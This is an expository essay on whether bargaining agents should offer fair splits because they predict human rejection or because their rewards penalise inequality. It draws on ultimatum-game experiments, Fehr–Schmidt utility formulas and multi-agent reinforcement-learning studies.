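# Predicting human punishment or sharing human fairness motives: two designs for reward-maximizing agents

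## The two designs and the games used to compare them

People often refuse a deal they regard as unfair, even when refusing leaves them with less money. Economists have documented this behavior since the early 1980s, mostly in laboratories and with modest sums. An artificial agent built to bargain or share resources with people will therefore have its offers rejected if they are too low. Designers can make such an agent offer fair terms in two broad ways. They can build an agent that is rewarded only for its own payoff but predicts accurately which offers people will refuse, or one whose reward falls whenever the outcome is unequal.

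An artificial agent has $10 to divide with a person. The agent proposes a split. If the person accepts, each gets the proposed share, and if the person refuses, neither gets anything. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, gave six language models this task, with sums from $10 to $10,000. An agent that offers $5 may have chosen that amount by predicting how the person would respond. For example, it might estimate that the person is certain to accept $5, 80 percent likely to accept $4, and 60 percent likely to accept $3. Offering $4 would give the agent an 80 percent chance of keeping $6, which is worth $4.80 on average. Offering $3 would give it a 60 percent chance of keeping $7, which is worth $4.20. Both are worse than a certain $5, so the agent offers half.

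A different agent can offer half without predicting how the person will respond. Suppose its designers subtract 0.6 from its reward for every dollar it ends up ahead of the person. If it keeps $6 and gives $4, it is $2 ahead and loses 1.2, so even if the person is sure to accept, its reward is 4.8, less than the 5 it would get from an even split. An observer who saw only the $5 offer could not tell which of the two agents had made it.

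An *anticipating agent* values only its own payoff and is fair when it predicts that people will reject or punish unfairness. An *inequity-averse agent* gets less reward when payoffs are unequal, whether or not anyone can punish it.

### The ultimatum game and the dictator game

The $10 bargain is an ultimatum game. A proposer offers a split of a fixed sum to a responder, who can only accept or reject it, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Güth and Kocher (2013) recall in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that Werner Güth obtained 1,000 German marks at a workshop in 1977, ran the first experiment with two students, and published the results with them in 1982. In the standard version, the players are anonymous strangers who play each other once. Fehr and Charness (2024) explain in *Social Preferences* that this rules out the hope of later favors and the wish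 to protect a reputation, either of which could make a selfish person look generous.

If both players care only about money, game theory predicts that the proposer will offer one cent, because the proposer knows the responder will take one cent over nothing. Economists derive this result by backward induction, solving the last decision first and then working backward. They call the outcome a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that each player's plan is the best available at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

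Without that last condition, any split can be an equilibrium, as Güth and Kocher point out. If the responder plans to refuse everything below $4, the proposer's best reply is to offer exactly $4, and the responder never has to carry out the plan. But a selfish responder who did receive an offer of $3 would take it, since $3 is better than nothing, so the threat is empty. An anticipating agent has a reason to be fair in a one-time bargain only because human responders do carry out threats of this kind.

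In the dictator game, the proposer, now called the dictator, still divides the sum, but the other player cannot reject the division. A selfish dictator would give nothing, but people give about 20 percent on average, according to Fehr and Charness.

### What people offer and what they refuse

Human players do not come close to the selfish prediction in the ultimatum game. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers covering 25 countries. Proposers offered 40.4 percent of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16.2 percent of offers. Averages vary a good deal between experiments. Among the studies Oosterbeek and colleagues discuss, one in Peru found a mean offer of 26 percent and one in Japan found 51 percent, though the groups were small (21 and 11 participants).

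Most individual offers are close to an even split. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, tabulated 875 offers from earlier experiments and found that 71 percent were between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, while fewer than 4 percent were below 20 percent. Güth and Kocher report that offers of 40 to 50 percent are almost always accepted and that the acceptance rate falls toward zero quite quickly for offers below 20 percent.

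An overall rejection rate of 16 percent understates how ready people are to refuse, because most proposers never make the offers that responders would turn down. The rejection rate at each size of offer is more useful. *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, part of CORE Econ's economics textbook, gives this rate for two groups that Joseph Henrich and colleagues studied in 2006.

| Share offered to the responder | Kenyan farmers who rejected | US students who rejected |
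|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 40% |
| 20% | 90% | 35% |
| 30% | 48% | 15% |
| 40% | 4% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

Each column, read in reverse, gives an *acceptance curve*, the probability that a responder accepts each amount offered. An anticipating agent has to learn this curve. Students and farmers respond similarly to even splits but very differently to low offers. About two in three students accept an offer of 20 percent, compared with one in ten farmers.

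The puzzle of the $5 offer also arises with human proposers, because offers in the ultimatum game cannot by themselves show whether a proposer is selfish or dislikes inequality. In the same data, the farmers' most common offer was 40 percent. CORE Econ calculates that a farmer who made this offer could expect to keep 58 percent of the sum on average, against 50 percent for an even split and 36 percent for an offer of 30 percent. The farmers therefore behaved as selfish proposers would if they foresaw rejection correctly. But they may equally have disliked inequality themselves, since they came from the same population as the responders who rejected low offers. Güth and Kocher leave both explanations open, and Oosterbeek and colleagues describe the usual reading as a mixture of the two.

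### Rejection as costly punishment

A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 gives up $2 and takes $8 away from the proposer. This is *costly punishment*, which means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce the payoff of someone who acted unfairly. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), a study of how people judge language models that bargain on someone's behalf, treats rejection as a sacrifice responders make to enforce a norm of fairness.

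Costly punishment also occurs outside the ultimatum game. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment in which a third player watches a dictator divide money with someone else and can then spend part of an endowment to fine the dictator. Many people pay to do so, although a selfish onlooker never would. In *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008) note that people punish even when they will not meet the other person again and so cannot gain from that person behaving better later.

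In the ultimatum game, the cost of punishing the proposer depends on the offer. When a responder rejects an offer of $2, each dollar the responder gives up costs the proposer $4. That falls to $1.50 at an offer of $4 and $1 at an offer of $5. The proposer loses less per dollar given up as offers become fairer, which fits the fall in rejections down the columns of the table.

### One kind of maximization, two kinds of reward

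Both designs are reward-maximizing agents, trained or built to choose whatever brings the highest expected reward. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and gradually shifts toward the actions that lead to higher totals. The inequity-averse agent maximizes its reward as fully as the anticipating agent does, but the two agents' rewards contain different things.

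Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) explicitly separate two kinds of reward in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. The environment gives each agent an extrinsic reward, such as one point for each apple it collects in a simulated orchard. Some agents also have an *intrinsic reward*, a term that the designers build into the agent. These agents use the same learning algorithm as the others, but it maximizes the sum of the two rewards rather than the extrinsic reward alone.

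The intrinsic term comes from the 1999 paper by Fehr and Schmidt, who were trying to explain human behavior and had no machines in mind. For two players, the utility of player 1 is

U₁ = x₁ − α · max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β · max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

where x₁ is the player's own payoff and x₂ is the other player's. In words: start with one's own payoff, subtract alpha times the amount by which the other is ahead, and subtract beta times the amount by which one is ahead oneself. Each "max" turns a negative gap into zero, so at most one of the two deductions applies at a time, and neither applies when payoffs are equal. Alpha is the *envy weight* and beta the *guilt weight*. Hughes and colleagues use the words envy and guilt loosely for the two terms, and in an artificial agent they name a subtraction and need not imply any feeling.

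Fehr and Schmidt restrict beta to between 0 and 1. At 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At 1, the player would be willing to throw a dollar away just to shrink the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible. Alpha has no upper limit, but they assume it is at least as large as beta, reasoning that people mind being behind more than being ahead. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined estimates from 40 articles and found averages of about 0.47 for alpha and 0.33 for beta, with wide variation between studies and between people, but alpha was larger in only 57 of 140 pairs of estimates.

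Those averages are good enough for a worked example. Let the proposer keep $8 and offer $2, so that the gap is $6.

- The proposer is ahead, so only the guilt weight counts: 8 − 0.33 × 6 = 6.02.
- The responder is behind, so only the envy weight counts: 2 − 0.47 × 6 = −0.82.

If the responder rejects the offer, both players get nothing. Their payoffs are equal, so the outcome is worth 0 to each. Accepting the $2 is worth −0.82 to the responder, who therefore rejects it. A selfish responder, with both weights at zero, would accept because $2 is better than nothing.

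The envy weight, α, also determines how much a player will pay to punish another. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α dollars, or about $3.13 when α is 0.47. Refusing $2 out of $10 costs the proposer $4 for each dollar the responder gives up, so a responder with this α would refuse.

Real responders have different envy weights, which produces an acceptance curve. To match earlier experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed a population in which 30 percent have an alpha of 0, 30 percent have 0.5, 30 percent have 1, and 10 percent have 4. The 70 percent with an alpha above 0 would refuse the $2. The Kenyan farmers rejected such offers more often than that, and the US students much less often.

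A proposer agent with the average human guilt weight values the 8 and 2 split at 6.02 and the even split at 5, so it would take the $8 if it could be sure of acceptance. With a guilt weight of 0.6, the figure used for the $5 offer at the start, the agent values the unequal split at only 4.4 and shares equally. Designers therefore can't guarantee fair offers just by building in some aversion to inequality. The outcome depends on the size of the weight, and Fehr and Schmidt derive the exact threshold.

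The difference between the designs can now be stated in one term. Let s be the amount offered out of $10, and let p(s) be the acceptance curve. An anticipating agent chooses the s that makes

p(s) × (10 − s)

as large as possible. An inequity-averse agent, for offers up to half, chooses the s that makes

p(s) × [(10 − s) − β(10 − 2s)]

as large as possible. Set beta to zero and the two expressions are identical. Nothing therefore prevents an inequity-averse agent from predicting rejection as well, and a sensible one would. What sets it apart is that it has a reason to offer more even when p(s) equals 1 for every offer. The designs differ as responders too. In a single encounter an anticipating agent accepts any positive offer, because a refusal would only cost it money, while an inequity-averse agent with a large enough envy weight refuses low offers just as many people do.

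De Jong and colleagues put the Fehr–Schmidt function directly into learning agents in 2008, arguing that purely self-interested agents may do badly when dealing with people. Hughes and colleagues extended it to games that run for many steps. Rewards in these games arrive at different times, so each agent compares running totals in which older rewards count for less. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) still treat this version as a standard method to improve on.

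Language models fit neither definition neatly. Araujo and Uhlig sort the models' offers into a payoff-maximizing pattern, a human-like pattern of inequality aversion, and an altruistic pattern in which the model gives away more than half. Average offers ran from 7.5 percent for GPT-5 mini to 67.9 percent for a small Llama model. These labels describe the models' offers and don't show whether anyone built a term for inequality into their training. A model's written reasoning sometimes gives more evidence about its design. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, found that DeepSeek-R1 worked through how little it could offer without risking rejection, as an anticipating agent would.

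### Where the designs might part

Both agents can offer $5 in the ultimatum game, so comparing them requires situations where their different reasons could lead to different offers. The simplest way to create one is to remove the person's right to refuse, which turns the ultimatum game into a dictator game. The agent that predicts punishment then has no rejection to avoid by making a fair offer, but the agent with fairness motives still loses reward for getting more than the person.

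Both agents face a challenge under *distribution shift*, when the conditions in which they act differ from those in which they were trained. An agent that learned its acceptance curve from the US students would badly mispredict which offers the Kenyan farmers would accept. Demir and colleagues study a different weakness of a fixed guilt weight, which is that it compares raw payoffs even between agents that never had the same chance to earn.

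People may also exploit the two designs differently. A person can bluff an anticipating agent about which offers she would refuse, and can hide part of her earnings from an inequity-averse agent so that it overestimates its lead.

Whether an agent is imitating fairness or motivated by it is the hardest distinction to test by watching its offers. An agent might offer the same splits as fair-minded people because it has learned what they will tolerate, or because its designers wrote a penalty for inequality into its reward. It is debatable whether either counts as caring about fairness.

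## The case for a self-interested agent that predicts rejection

An anticipating agent needs an acceptance curve and a rule for choosing among offers, but it doesn't need to judge which splits are fair. The case for this design is that prediction alone will make the agent treat people fairly if they refuse or punish unfair treatment often enough to make it unprofitable.

### Choosing the best offer

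Let R be the sum to divide and s the amount the agent offers. As in the $10 bargain, the agent's expected payoff is

(R − s) × p(s)

A higher offer leaves the agent with less from each deal but makes a deal more likely. At the best offer these two effects cancel out, which in calculus means that the slope of the expected payoff is zero:

(R − s) × p′(s) = p(s)

Here p′(s) is the slope of the acceptance curve, or how fast the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. The left side is the benefit of offering slightly more, which is the added chance of a deal multiplied by what the deal is worth to the agent. The right side is what the agent gives up by offering more, which it loses only when the responder accepts. The agent should keep raising its offer while the left side is larger.

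An invented curve makes this concrete. Let R be $10, and let acceptance follow

p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − 2.5)/0.5))

This is a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. Half of responders accept $2.50, the curve's midpoint, and the scale of 0.5 sets how gradually acceptance rises around that point. The numbers are hypothetical.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Agent's share of the deal | Expected payoff |
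|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5% | $9 | $0.4 |
| $2 | 27% | $8 | $2.2 |
| $3 | 73% | $7 | $5.1 |
| $4 | 95% | $6 | $5.7 |
| $5 | 99% | $5 | $5.0 |

A selfish agent that deals in whole dollars therefore offers $4. If it can also offer cents, its best offer is about $3.72, which 92 percent of responders accept. Half of them would accept $2.50, but the agent offers $1.22 more because a refusal would cost it more than $6.

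Some of the agent's generosity comes from not knowing which kind of responder it has met, so it also offers more when responders differ more from one another. The best offer falls to $2.92 if the scale is 0.1, where nearly everyone's limit is close to $2.50, and rises to $4.09 if the scale is 1.

### Learning the curve from people

An agent that bargains with strangers has to estimate how likely they are to accept each offer, without the thousands of practice rounds a simulation would allow. *Gender-Sensitive Automated Negotiators* (Katz and Kraus, 2007) describes an algorithm that learns within a short series of bargains. The agent starts with no record of earlier bargains. It meets each person only once, so it models the population rather than the individual.

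After an acceptance, the agent updates its estimates as though the responder had also accepted every higher offer and a range of lower ones. After a refusal, it treats every lower offer and some higher ones as refused too. It then makes the offer with the highest estimated payoff. Suppose it is dividing 100 points and its first offer, 80, is accepted. It offers the next person 40, and if that person refuses, its formula raises the next offer to 60. The adjustments shrink with every round as the estimates get closer to how people behave.

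The approach seems to work. In *Efficient Bidding Strategies for Simultaneous Cliff-Edge Environments*, Katz and Kraus extended the algorithm to auctions and to ultimatum games with several responders at once. Their agent earned more than rival algorithms and more than people doing the same tasks. It used the same settings throughout and had no knowledge of each game's rules.

Its one assumption about people was that a higher offer is never less likely to succeed. This is usually true, but CORE Econ notes that responders in Papua New Guinea commonly refused offers of more than half, perhaps because they disliked inequality even in their own favor, or because a large gift would have left them with a debt that was hard to repay. An agent that took such a refusal as a sign that it should offer more would be mistaken.

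### Adding fines and repeated dealings

A partner can accept a poor split and retaliate afterward, or an onlooker can pay to fine the agent. Let f(s) be the fine the agent expects after a deal at s, meaning the size of the fine multiplied by its probability. The expected payoff becomes

p(s) × (R − s − f(s))

Suppose the agent expects a fine of 90 cents for each dollar its offer falls short of half. On the invented curve, offering $4 is now worth $4.86 and offering $5 is worth $4.97, so the agent shares equally. With a fine of 50 cents per dollar, the $4 offer would be worth $5.24, so the agent would still offer $4.

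If nobody can refuse, so that p(s) is always 1, only the fine gives the agent a reason to share. The agent offers half when the expected fine exceeds one dollar per dollar of shortfall, and nothing when it is less.

This kind of fine has the same mathematical form as the guilt weight. Each dollar the agent offers below half widens its lead by two dollars, so a guilt weight of 0.6 reduces its reward by 1.2 per dollar of shortfall. A selfish agent that expects a fine of $1.20 per dollar of shortfall will therefore make the same offers as an inequity-averse agent with a guilt weight of 0.6 and no fine. An outside authority can make a selfish agent behave like a fair-minded one for as long as it keeps imposing the fine.

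Repeated dealings bring in the future. Let g be the extra amount the agent gains now by treating a partner unfairly, q the probability that the partner retaliates, and L what retaliation costs the agent in each later dealing. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of a dollar in the next dealing. It is lower when the agent is impatient or when the two may never meet again. Unfair treatment does not pay if

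g ≤ q × L × δ / (1 − δ)

If an agent divides $10 with the same partner every week and normally keeps $5, keeping $8 this week gains it $3. If the partner is certain to walk away afterward, the agent loses $5 in every later week, so an even split earns at least as much whenever δ is at least 0.375. If the partner walks away only one time in five, δ has to be at least 0.75. The formula also assumes that the dealings have no known end. If two selfish players both know which week is the last, neither has a reason to share fairly in that week and, by backward induction, in any earlier week.

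The anticipating agent also has a reason to punish when refusing an offer can raise later ones. In a single encounter it accepts any positive offer. But *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents* (Santos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2019) describes a model by Nowak, Page and Sigmund in which proposers can find out how a responder has behaved before, so the responder profits from a reputation for refusing low offers. For example, if refusing $2 today would raise every later offer by $1, and the discount factor δ is 0.9, the refusal costs $2 and brings later gains worth $9 today.

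Reputation may matter less in practice than in this calculation. De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls simulated learning agents that played many games with neighbors in a network in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*. Agents that could change their connections agreed on a common strategy much more easily, but reputation had no convincing benefit.

### Whether people's own offers maximize income

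An agent that predicts rejection would treat people about as well as they treat one another if people offer each other whatever pays best, and worse if people offer more than that.

Students' offers in the ultimatum game come close to maximizing their income, given how often offers are actually rejected. Economists usually cite as evidence a 1991 study by Alvin Roth and colleagues, who ran the game in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo. Among the US students in the CORE Econ data, the most common offer, 30 percent, also earned the most on average.

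The students' data are weak evidence of careful calculation, though. At the rejection rates in the previous section's table, an offer of 30 percent earned the proposer an average of 59.5 percent of the sum, while offers of 10 and 40 percent both earned 54 percent. Missing the best offer cost a student very little, so students with quite different motives could have made offers near it.

Small-scale societies provide a harder test. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2004), in *Estimating risk aversion from Ultimatum Game data*, set out a method for comparing actual offers with the best ones. They fitted a logistic rejection curve to each group's data. Because many samples were small, they then redrew each sample 10,000 times and fitted a new curve each time, to imitate proposers who had each seen slightly different behavior. Each imaginary proposer chose the offer that maximized

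p(s) × (R − s)^r

where r measures attitude to risk. At r = 1 the proposer cares only about the average payoff, as in the rule above, and at lower values the proposer will give up some of that average for a surer deal.

The fieldwork covered 15 societies, and wherever the team could estimate the income-maximizing offer, the average actual offer was higher. For the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, and for Sangu farmers, the gap was small enough to be consistent with maximizing income. For most of the other groups, it was too large to explain by any reasonable aversion to risk. For risk aversion to explain the Shona offers in Zimbabwe, a proposer would have had to value 4 cents for certain as much as an even chance of $9. When the researchers measured attitudes to risk directly among the Mapuche and the Sangu, they found that both groups liked gambles.

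On the invented curve, ordinary caution raises the best offer only from $3.72 to $3.83. This uses an r of 0.81, which Henrich and colleagues took as realistic based on earlier experiments on risk.

Pessimism about rejection explains the offers better. In several groups, the average offer was just above the best offer for someone with the most pessimistic beliefs the data allowed. The average was 44 percent among the Shona, where the best offer was 40 percent, and 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru, where it was 25 percent. Proposers behaved as if they had a good idea of the highest offer anyone might refuse, assumed it would be refused, and offered slightly more. A selfish proposer who dislikes unknown odds could do this, and so could someone who wanted to avoid the insult of a refusal.

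An experiment without human responders separates these motives from fairness. In *On the Stochasticity of Ultimatum Games*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2022) had people make offers to a computer, which accepted four offers with probabilities of 44, 55, 70 and 100 percent. The lowest offer earned the most on average. Even participants who were shown these probabilities offered substantially more than the minimum, but somewhat less than participants who had to discover them.

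Qi and colleagues traced part of the excess to difficulty reasoning about chance. They asked participants to guess a series of random outcomes in which one result was more likely than the other. The best strategy is to guess the more likely result every time, but many people spread their guesses in proportion to the odds. Participants who made this mistake also made significantly higher offers, as did those who were highly risk-averse.

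There is also evidence that proposers consider the risk of refusal. Sunder and Lin (2001), in *Using Experimental Data to Model Bargaining Behavior in Ultimatum Games*, added the probability of rejection to a model of the proposer's decision, and found that models in which acceptance depends on the size of the offer fit earlier experiments better. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, asked proposers how likely they thought acceptance was and combined the answers with their choices. They found that in the Dutch population, differences in how much people care about equality matter a good deal for what dictators give and what responders refuse, but less for ultimatum offers, which also depend on what the proposer expects the responder to do.

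Predicting rejection explains much of what human proposers offer, but people also offer more than would maximize their expected earnings, out of caution, confusion or concern for the other person. An agent that accurately estimates how likely each offer is to be rejected, and calculates correctly, won't add this extra amount. People who bargain with it can expect somewhat worse terms than they would get from one another.

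### Arguments for leaving fairness out of the reward

The simplest argument is that the designers do not have to decide what fairness is. Designers of an inequity-averse agent must choose an envy weight and a guilt weight, and estimates of these in people vary widely. An anticipating agent needs only the acceptance curve, which it can learn from what people accept and refuse. Katz and Kraus make the related point that the game-theoretic equilibrium is a poor guide to bargaining with people, because people do not play it. Their agent does not need to know whether people refuse out of anger, principle or a dislike of inequality.

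The agent also adapts to its partner's standards rather than imposing its designer's. It would offer the Kenyan farmers 40 percent and the US students 30 percent. In the same series of experiments, according to CORE Econ, people in rural Missouri refused low offers even more often than the farmers did, and almost every proposer there offered half. One fixed guilt weight would be unlikely to match the standards of all three groups.

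But this flexibility means that the agent offers less to people who will accept less. Katz and Kraus had their agent keep separate records for men and women and use them whenever the best offer to one group had been higher than the best offer to the other for three rounds in a row. This raised the agent's earnings in almost all of the four settings. Many people would consider it unfair in itself to treat two people in the same position differently because of their sex. A self-interested agent that tracks tolerance could do the same with age, income or nationality.

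Accepting an offer also may not mean regarding it as fair. Someone who badly needs $2 may take it and still feel cheated. The acceptance curve measures what people will tolerate, which depends on how much they need the money as well as on their standards of fairness.

Economists who work on mechanism design would stress a different advantage, that an anticipating agent responds predictably to incentives. Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules so that self-interested players, who each know things the others don't, still produce a good outcome. It works best when players respond predictably. On the invented curve, increasing the expected fine from 50 to 90 cents per dollar of shortfall raises the agent's offer from $4 to $5. A regulator or a marketplace could use such a fine to get fair treatment without access to the agent's code or its reward.

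Voting rules can have a similar effect. Santos and colleagues asked people online to propose splits to groups, where either one responder or all of them had to accept. People offered more when everyone had to accept, and an anticipating agent would do the same. If four responders each followed the invented curve, the agent's best offer would be about $2.68 when one acceptance was enough and $4.39 when all four had to accept.

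Incentives can also lead the agent to offer less. CORE Econ reports an experiment in which two responders competed for the same offer, and the proposer needed only one of them to accept. The average accepted offer fell from 43 percent of the sum to 26 percent. Responders refused less often because refusing no longer guaranteed that the proposer would be punished, since the other responder might accept. Even if the lowest offer each responder would accept stayed the same, competition would lead the agent to offer less. On the invented curve, its best whole-dollar offer drops from $4 to $3, and its expected payoff rises from $5.70 to $6.50.

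The last argument concerns the principal, the economists' term for the person on whose behalf the agent bargains. A principal who wants profit has reason to prefer an agent that pursues profit. On the invented curve, an inequity-averse agent with a guilt weight of 0.6 would offer $5 and earn its principal about 75 cents less per bargain than a selfish agent would. The principal would be paying for the designers' preference. With the average human guilt weight of 0.33, however, the inequity-averse agent offers $4, as the selfish agent does, and the principal loses nothing. The argument therefore matters only when the built-in concern for equality is strong enough to change the offer. It also does not apply to a principal who wants to treat people well, or to a public body that has obligations to both sides.

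### How much depends on people punishing

The case depends on partners being willing to pay to punish unfairness, and some people rarely do. In the same fieldwork in small-scale societies, the Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received, although 47 percent of those offers were for 30 percent of the sum or less. More than three quarters of the offers to the Machiguenga were below 30 percent, and responders rejected only one. Tsimane proposers still offered 37 percent on average. An anticipating agent that learned from these responders would have no reason to offer that much, and would keep lowering its offers until people began to refuse.

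Higher stakes can also reduce punishment. Polachek and colleagues describe an experiment in northeast India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, in which responders became less likely to reject low offers as the sums grew.

It is also uncertain whether people punish machines as they punish each other. Santos and colleagues note that unfair offers from other people activate brain areas associated with anger and disgust, and suggest that people may respond differently to an artificial agent because they assign blame differently. If people take a low offer from a machine less personally, they will refuse it less often, and a selfish agent that learns this will offer less than it would if they thought it was human.

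The agent must also expect the punishment, because self-interest produces fair offers only when the agent accurately predicts how people behave. When Polachek and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 propose splits in the ultimatum game, its most common offer was one rupee, even though its written reasoning covered the risk of rejection. That offer would earn the most if responders cared only about money, but most human responders would refuse it.

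Even where nobody punishes, the agent still needs no theory of fairness and still earns its principal as much as possible. But it stops following its partners' standards, because it learns about them only through refusals and reprisals. If every offer succeeds and the agent expects no fine and no further dealings, its expected payoff is R − s, and its best offer is zero.

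## The case for an agent with its own aversion to inequality

An inequity-averse agent's guilt weight determines whether it shares when nobody can refuse its offer, and its envy weight determines the smallest offer it will accept from others. Fehr and Schmidt calculated the exact threshold at which each weight changes the agent's choice.

### Two thresholds

Let the sum be 1, so that s is the share offered, and suppose that s is less than half. The proposer is then ahead by 1 − 2s. Accepting is worth

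s − α(1 − 2s)

to the responder, and refusing is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts only if

s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

A responder with no envy accepts any offer. The smallest share a responder accepts rises with the envy weight α. It is 20 percent of the sum when α is one third and 30 percent when α is 0.75, and it approaches half without reaching it. Nunnari and Pozzi's estimate of the average envy weight, about 0.47, gives a minimum share of 24 percent. They put a 95 percent probability on the true average being between 0.30 and 0.64, which corresponds to minimum shares of 19 to 28 percent.

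Fehr and Schmidt assumed a population with alphas of 0, 0.5, 1 and 4. The lowest offers these responders accept are 0, 25, 33 and 44 percent, respectively. The acceptance rate therefore rises in steps as offers increase, reaching 60 percent for an offer of 30 percent and 90 percent for an offer of 40 percent. The Kenyan farmers accepted these offers 52 and 96 percent of the time.

If the offer is more than half, the responder gets more than the proposer, and accepting is worth s − β(2s − 1). This is positive for every β below 1, so the formula implies that nobody refuses a generous offer. It cannot explain why some responders in Papua New Guinea refused such offers.

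Now take a proposer whose offer nobody can reject. For offers up to half, its utility is

(1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

Each dollar the proposer gives away narrows its lead by two dollars, which reduces its penalty for inequality by 2β. If β is above one half, that reduction outweighs the lost dollar, so the proposer splits the sum equally; if β is below one half, it keeps everything.

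An agent with the average estimated human aversion to being ahead, a guilt weight of 0.33, would give nothing in a dictator game. Designers who want an agent to share when nobody can object have to give it a higher guilt weight.

People do not behave in this all-or-nothing way. Fehr and Schmidt concede that the data clearly refute the prediction. In one dictator experiment they discuss, about 20 percent of people gave nothing, 20 percent gave half, and the other 60 percent gave something in between. In another, only about 20 percent gave an amount in between. Their suggested remedy is to let the penalty grow faster as the lead widens. For example, if the penalty is b times the square of the lead, and b is more than a quarter, the best share to give is

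1/2 − 1/(8b)

With b at 0.42 the agent gives about 20 percent, which is the human average.

The straight-line penalty is less of a problem for a designer who only wants equal splits. With one partner, any guilt weight between 0.5 and 1 produces the same division, so the designer doesn't need a precise estimate. In a group the threshold is higher, because the formula averages the agent's lead over each of the other players. Giving away a dollar in a group of n narrows that average lead by n/(n − 1) dollars, so the agent gives only if its guilt weight is above (n − 1)/n. With five players the threshold is 0.8, so an agent with a guilt weight of 0.6 would give nothing, even though it would share equally with a single partner.

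### The first learning agents with this utility

De Jong and colleagues tested whether learning automata, which are among the simplest reinforcement learners, could find these solutions by trial and error. Each automaton kept a bell curve over the amounts it might demand out of 100. In every round it tried the demand at the center of the curve and another drawn at random, then moved the center toward the demand with the higher reward. The reward was the Fehr–Schmidt utility, with an envy weight of 0.6, instead of the raw payoff.

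| Guilt weight | Responder can reject | Predicted split | Average learned split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | 50 / 50 | 50.1 / 49.9 |
| 0.3 | No | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 72.7 / 27.3 | 72.3 / 27.7 |

The averages, taken over 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each, closely match the thresholds. Guilt produced the fair division only when its weight was 0.7. At 0.3, the automaton offered about 28 because the responder would have refused anything below 27. An agent that anticipates punishment would be fair for the same reason. The responder was also simulated and followed the same formula, so the experiment shows that automata can learn what the equations predict, but it doesn't test those predictions against people.

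This utility can be hard to learn from because the agent's reward rises steadily as it demands more, then drops to zero once the other side refuses. In a second game, two agents named their demands at the same time, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100. With the standard learning rule, no run kept to a workable division. De Jong and colleagues then limited the size of each adjustment and made an agent lower its demand whenever both of its attempts had failed. Every run then succeeded, and the agents settled at about 48 each.

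De Jong and Tuyls (2010) later argued in *Human-inspired computational fairness* that such agents could maximize their profit against people if designers estimated those people's envy and guilt weights. They described the agents as "just fair enough." But an anticipating agent could use the formula in the same way to model the other person, without making it part of its own reward.

### Comparing rewards over time

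For longer games, where rewards arrive at different times, Hughes and colleagues had agents compare running totals that fade at each step:

eᵢ(t) = γλ · eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here rᵢ(t) is what agent i earns from the environment at step t, γ is the discount factor that the agent applies to future rewards, and λ is a setting that makes old rewards fade faster. The agent then maximizes a reward that compares these totals:

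uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

N is the number of agents, and each sum runs over all the others. Every agent can see everyone's running total at every step.

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. That guilt weight matters much more here than in a one-shot game, where it would have almost no effect, because the agent is penalized repeatedly for the same lead. Suppose γλ is 0.9, and an agent that is already ahead of everyone eats an apple worth one point. Its total rises by 1, of which 0.9 remains at the next step, 0.81 at the one after, and so on. These amounts add up to 10. If the agent stays ahead, the guilt penalties for that apple add up to about half a point, ignoring discounting.

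At a guilt weight of 0.1, the penalty cancels the whole value of the apple, and at any higher weight the agent does better to leave it uneaten. If γλ were 0.99, a weight of 0.01 would be enough to cancel the apple's value. In the one-shot formula, an agent becomes willing to throw money away only when β reaches 1. The effect of a weight therefore depends on how quickly the totals fade, so designers cannot use the threshold of one half or the human average of 0.33 to choose a value for a long game.

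### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two simulated games. Each agent saw only a small area around itself and learned with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the actions.

In the first game, Cleanup, agents earn one point for each apple they collect in a field. The apples depend on a separate body of water that slowly fills with waste, and none grow once the waste covers 40 percent of it. Agents can clear the waste, but they have to leave the field to do it and earn nothing for the work. Each episode starts with the water too dirty for apples to grow, so nobody earns anything until someone cleans. Once others are cleaning, an agent earns more by staying in the field.

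In Harvest, which has no cleaning task, an apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. The chance of regrowth at each step is 5 percent with three or more apples close by, 0.5 percent with one, and zero with none. Agents that take every apple in a patch destroy it for the rest of the 1,000-step episode, but if an agent holds back, another may take the apples it left.

In both games, an agent can also fire a beam that fines another agent 50 points. The agent that fires it loses 1 point, but only if the beam hits.

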